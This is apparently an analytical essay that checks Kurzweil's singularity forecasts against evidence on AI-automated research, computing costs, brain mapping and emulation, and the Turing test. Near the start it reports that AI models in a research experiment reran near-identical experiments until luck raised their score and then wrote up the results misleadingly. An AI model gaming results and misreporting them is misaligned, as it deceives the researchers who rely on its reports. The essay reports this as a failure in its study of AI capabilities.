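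The agents did all the engineering, though nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had asked for predictions expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents showed poor judgment. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept pursuing the same unpromising ideas. Both finished with more than half of their usage budget unused. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers is a very small sample, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways in a repeat of one experiment.

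In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) ran a test that comes closer to self-improvement, in which AI models had to invent a better way of training AI models. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on the specialized chips used to train AI models. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

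Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and then wrote up the results misleadingly. This matters for Goertzel's chain because M1 has to recognize a better M2 as well as build one. A system that mistakes luck for progress, or reports it as progress, could pass on a worse design. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers rejected the agents' weak papers, but they couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognized quality or just rejected everything, because the experiment included no good papers.

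Newer models may do better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score on Owen and Bye's task, but it had probably seen the human method during training, and it still didn't match the original result. Anthropic also finds that its models' judgment is improving. It collected 129 moments when a researcher's choice had sent a project off course and asked the models what they would have done. Another Claude model preferred the AI's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. The comparison favors the models because it includes only moments when the human had chosen badly, but the trend is still informative.

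### How large the gain per step is

The evidence supports Goertzel over McDermott on whether a general theory is needed. Engineers have greatly improved AI systems without any equivalent of Bernoulli's principle, and AI systems now help them make these improvements.

It is much less informative about whether the gains shrink. Speeding up part of the work has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose AI systems take over tasks that used to fill 80% of a research team's time, and do them 52 times as fast. The other 20% takes as long as before, so the project goes only about 4.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI systems couldn't make it go more than 5 times as fast. Anthropic believes that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5% and experiments took no time to run, the ceiling would be 20 times. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how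 much of AI progress depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores, and the size of the gain depends heavily on this.

Also, Chalmers's δ measures how much more capable each system is than the one that built it, rather than speed. The rise from 3 to 52 on Anthropic's test shows that later models are better at one kind of design work, but the test can't separate the help of earlier models from the contribution of Anthropic's staff and computing power. Kirgis and colleagues mention a more direct example from OpenAI, which said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train another model and saved its researchers several weeks. But the other model was smaller than Sol, and in a chain like Goertzel's each mind has to build a better one.

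A proper test would give successive models the same computing budget, have each build a successor, and compare how well those successors build the next model. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the existing debate relies on shaky data and assumptions, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Epoch AI has also listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it, which would let researchers track the decline in the human share of the work. Researchers may need to act soon, because the evaluation group METR reported in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

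## What has happened since 2006 to computing power, brain scanning and AI

Kurzweil kept both of his main dates, 2029 and 2045, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The first is now about three years away, so there is enough evidence to check each step of his argument. AI has advanced quickly, even though computing power has grown somewhat more slowly than he expected and brain scanning has improved much more slowly.

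### Computing power

On the plain trend, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2025, but it bought about a hundredth of that. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the average dollar spent on AI chips in late 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on, so a calculation with 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, counts as 16 bit-operations. For 16-bit calculations, $1,000 therefore bought about 9 × 10¹³ per second, and 10¹⁶ per second cost about $114,000.

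The result for gaming hardware is similar. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* adds a 2023 graphics card to Kurzweil's chart. At that card's price, $1,000 bought about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second. Neither figure includes the rest of the computer.

Kurzweil's forecast required the computing power that $1,000 buys to double about 23 times between 2005 and 2025. It doubled about 16 times, or once every 15 months. He also expected the doublings to speed up, but they haven't. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, which means it doubles every 1.7 years. If that continues, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2037. Still, $1,000 buys tens of thousands of times as much computing as it did in 2005.

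These comparisons are rough because chip ratings and brain estimates measure different things. A chip's rating is its peak speed, and real programs often run well below it while the chip waits for data. Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second is an estimate of the arithmetic needed to reproduce what the brain does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million calculations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, simulating a brain of 86 billion neurons would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second. That range lies between Kurzweil's figure for matching the brain and his figure for emulating it.

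The same brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes of memory, or the combined capacity of 4,500 to 9,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips. A chart of calculations per second leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which Zanichelli and colleagues say now limit large brain simulations more than raw speed does.

The $1,000 price has mattered less than Kurzweil's charts suggest, because the companies that build AI spend billions. AI chip sales totaled about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. At their peak ratings, those chips could do about 5 × 10²¹ calculations per second, half a million times Kurzweil's figure for a brain.

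The slower trend matters more for Kurzweil's 2045 prediction. He expected that by the early 2030s the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing and get 10²⁶ calculations per second for it. At the current rate of improvement, $1 trillion won't buy that much computing power until about 2043.

### Brain scanning

Kurzweil wrote that the resolution and bandwidth of brain scanning were doubling every year. The nearest measure in Zanichelli and colleagues' review is the data rate of neural recordings, which depends on how many neurons researchers record at once and how often they sample each one. This rate has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, or one doubling every two and a half years. Doubling every year would have increased it more than 100,000-fold. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports even slower growth in the number of neurons recorded at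 once, about a hundredfold in 25 years.

Nobody has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling the neurons apart. Even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, the best recordings cover about half.

Maps of the brain's wiring have advanced further. To make one, researchers cut a dead brain into slices tens of nanometers thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from one slice to the next. The largest finished map by number of neurons covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly and includes 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*).

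| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | about 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimeter of cortex, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimeter of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain |

The mouse and human maps are also much less finished than they look in the table. The piece of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections, but people have checked the tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human piece, they have fully checked 104 neurons.

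The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Much of the saving so far came from AI programs that trace neurons automatically. Kurzweil expected brain scans to help engineers build AI, but AI has contributed more to brain mapping than it has gained from it.

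### Whether a map explains a brain

The roundworm is the best test of McDermott's objection that better scans don't by themselves bring understanding, because researchers published its wiring in 1986. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was starting a project to simulate the worm, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports that it was still open.

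Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring map predicts its neurons' responses to one another. They used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 living worms and recorded how the other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. They then simulated the same experiment using connection strengths from the map. The simulation predicted the size of the responses less accurately than guessing the average for every pair would have. When they adjusted the strength and sign of each connection to fit the measurements, the agreement improved but remained poor. Part of the reason is that worm neurons also release molecules that drift to neurons they have no connection with, and wiring maps don't show these signals.

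Still, the map contains a lot of information. The same laboratory later trained a model on some of these measurements and allowed signals to travel only along mapped connections. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, the model could infer the remaining responses, but it did badly when the researchers scrambled the map. So the wiring matters, but the researchers needed recordings from living worms to learn how signals move through it. The neuroscientist Hannes Buelow, who didn't take part, cautioned that nobody can yet say which pathways in the model produce its predictions. Researchers can evidently use a model to predict a brain's responses without understanding how the model or the brain works.

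An experiment on the fruit fly is more encouraging for people who want to copy brains. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned a fly's wiring map into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons, using neuron settings from an earlier model and no training. They connected the network to a simulated body with two fixed rules. One turned smells and approaching objects into sensory signals, and the other turned the activity of leg and steering neurons into movement.

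The simulated fly reached 95% of the odor sources in nine arenas with obstacles. When the researchers shuffled the wiring so that each neuron had the same number of connections but to different neurons, the fly reached 18%. Copying a brain without a theory worked well for this behavior, although Kurzweil thought that approach was unlikely to work.

It worked less well elsewhere. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and seven passed outright. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump fired when it should have, but the signal never reached the jumping muscle, because real flies also have an electrical connection there that is missing from the map. Smells activated 68% of the cells in the region where flies learn about odors, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. The researchers fixed this by reducing one class of connections to 15% of its original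 strength.

These repairs support both McDermott and Goertzel. As Goertzel expected, Minnick and colleagues learned from experimenting on a copy. By cutting, shuffling and adding connections, they found out which missing details mattered. But they could recognize the errors only because biologists had spent decades studying real flies, and nobody knows the human circuits for language or planning as well.

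People also disagree about what counts as a successful brain emulation. Carboncopies, an organization that works on brain emulation, wrote in December 2025 that there was no validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. The startup Eon Systems says it has a complete fruit fly emulation running in a virtual body and plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The mouse plan looks very ambitious, given how little of a mouse brain anyone has mapped.

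### How engineers built current AI

Engineers built today's leading AI systems without scanning a brain. A large language model is an artificial neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. During training, the network reads a passage and predicts the next word or part of a word. A standard procedure then changes each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of words, many of them from the Internet. They then train the network on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, and on problems, such as programming tasks, where a computer can check the result.

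Neuroscience did influence the design of neural networks. Their basic units are simplified neurons that researchers proposed in the 1940s, and a later design for recognizing images drew on experiments on cats' vision from around 1960. Kurzweil expected the brain to loosely inspire some AI methods in this way. But these ideas were decades old when he wrote, so they don't support his argument based on improving brain scanners.

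Computing power mattered at least as much as Kurzweil said it would. He expected engineers to use it to run software that they had found by scanning brains, but developers used it to find the software by training neural networks. Nobody knows how to write a program that can discuss any subject, but this method can produce one if the network is large enough and is trained on enough text. The basic training procedure was well known in the 1980s, when computers were too slow for it to produce anything like this.

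Methods have improved too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. Chips that improve by 49% a year can explain only a small part of this, and better algorithms and economic forces also contributed. Kurzweil's six-year doubling time for programmers' productivity looks too pessimistic by comparison.

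McDermott was right that understanding would lag, since developers still only partly understand their own models. But they could improve on a model without fully understanding it by training a larger network, measuring its performance and keeping the changes that helped.

Slow progress in simulating brains has been a poor guide to progress in AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) pointed out that after a decade of work nobody could get a simulated roundworm to crawl or eat, and concluded that "Something's missing on the algorithm side." The forecast didn't assume that AI would come from brain simulation, but it treated the worm as a sign of how far AI had to go. Since then, simulated worms have learned to crawl in realistic zigzags and little more, while AI systems have gone from helping programmers to writing most of the code at a leading AI company.

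Language models also don't count as brain emulations, even when they converse fluently. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model trained on one person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if somebody asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

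Goertzel came closer than Kurzweil or McDermott to describing the approach that worked. In his 2007 reply, he proposed that AI systems could learn language from masses of people online, by controlling characters in virtual worlds and interacting with the human players. A character could then connect the word "ball" with a ball it had just fetched. He was right that the language would come from masses of people online, but language models had no body or anyone to talk to, and learned mostly from text that people had already written for each other. Conversations with users came later, after the models had learned to write fluently.

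### How close the 2029 date looks

Kurzweil's marker for human-level AI is the Turing test, and machines can already pass a short version of it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had each judge exchange messages with a person and a program for five minutes and then decide which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular kind of character, and 36% of the time without those instructions. They chose ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

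Kurzweil has a bet that requires much more than a five-minute chat. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet him that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake. Under their rules, three judges each interview the machine and three people, spending two hours with each. The machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges also have to rank it as at least as human as two of the three people. Over two hours, a judge can teach the candidate a new game or return to something it said earlier. The machine also has to hide abilities that people lack, such as translating a poem into twelve languages in a few seconds.

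The clearest remaining weakness of AI models is the poor judgment they showed in the research experiments by Kirgis and colleagues and by Owen and Bye. This is a serious fault in a researcher, but it is much narrower than the faults of any AI system in 2005, and it seems to be shrinking. Human-level AI by 2029 therefore looks like a realistic possibility. A machine that could win Kurzweil's bet by then looks even more likely, because it could do so without matching people across the range of intellectual tasks.

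Kurzweil's own confidence adds little to this. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) checked the predictions for 2009 that he made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The predictions were split into 172 statements, and nine volunteers judged as many as they could in random order, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 judgments, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false". The volunteers couldn't classify the rest.

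Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive, because many of the predictions were specific and covered a decade of fast change. But reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. The gap suggests that he doesn't learn much from his misses, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend paying more attention to his model of exponential trends in computing than to his personal judgment. He relied heavily on that judgment when he expected brain scans to supply the software by the mid-2020s.
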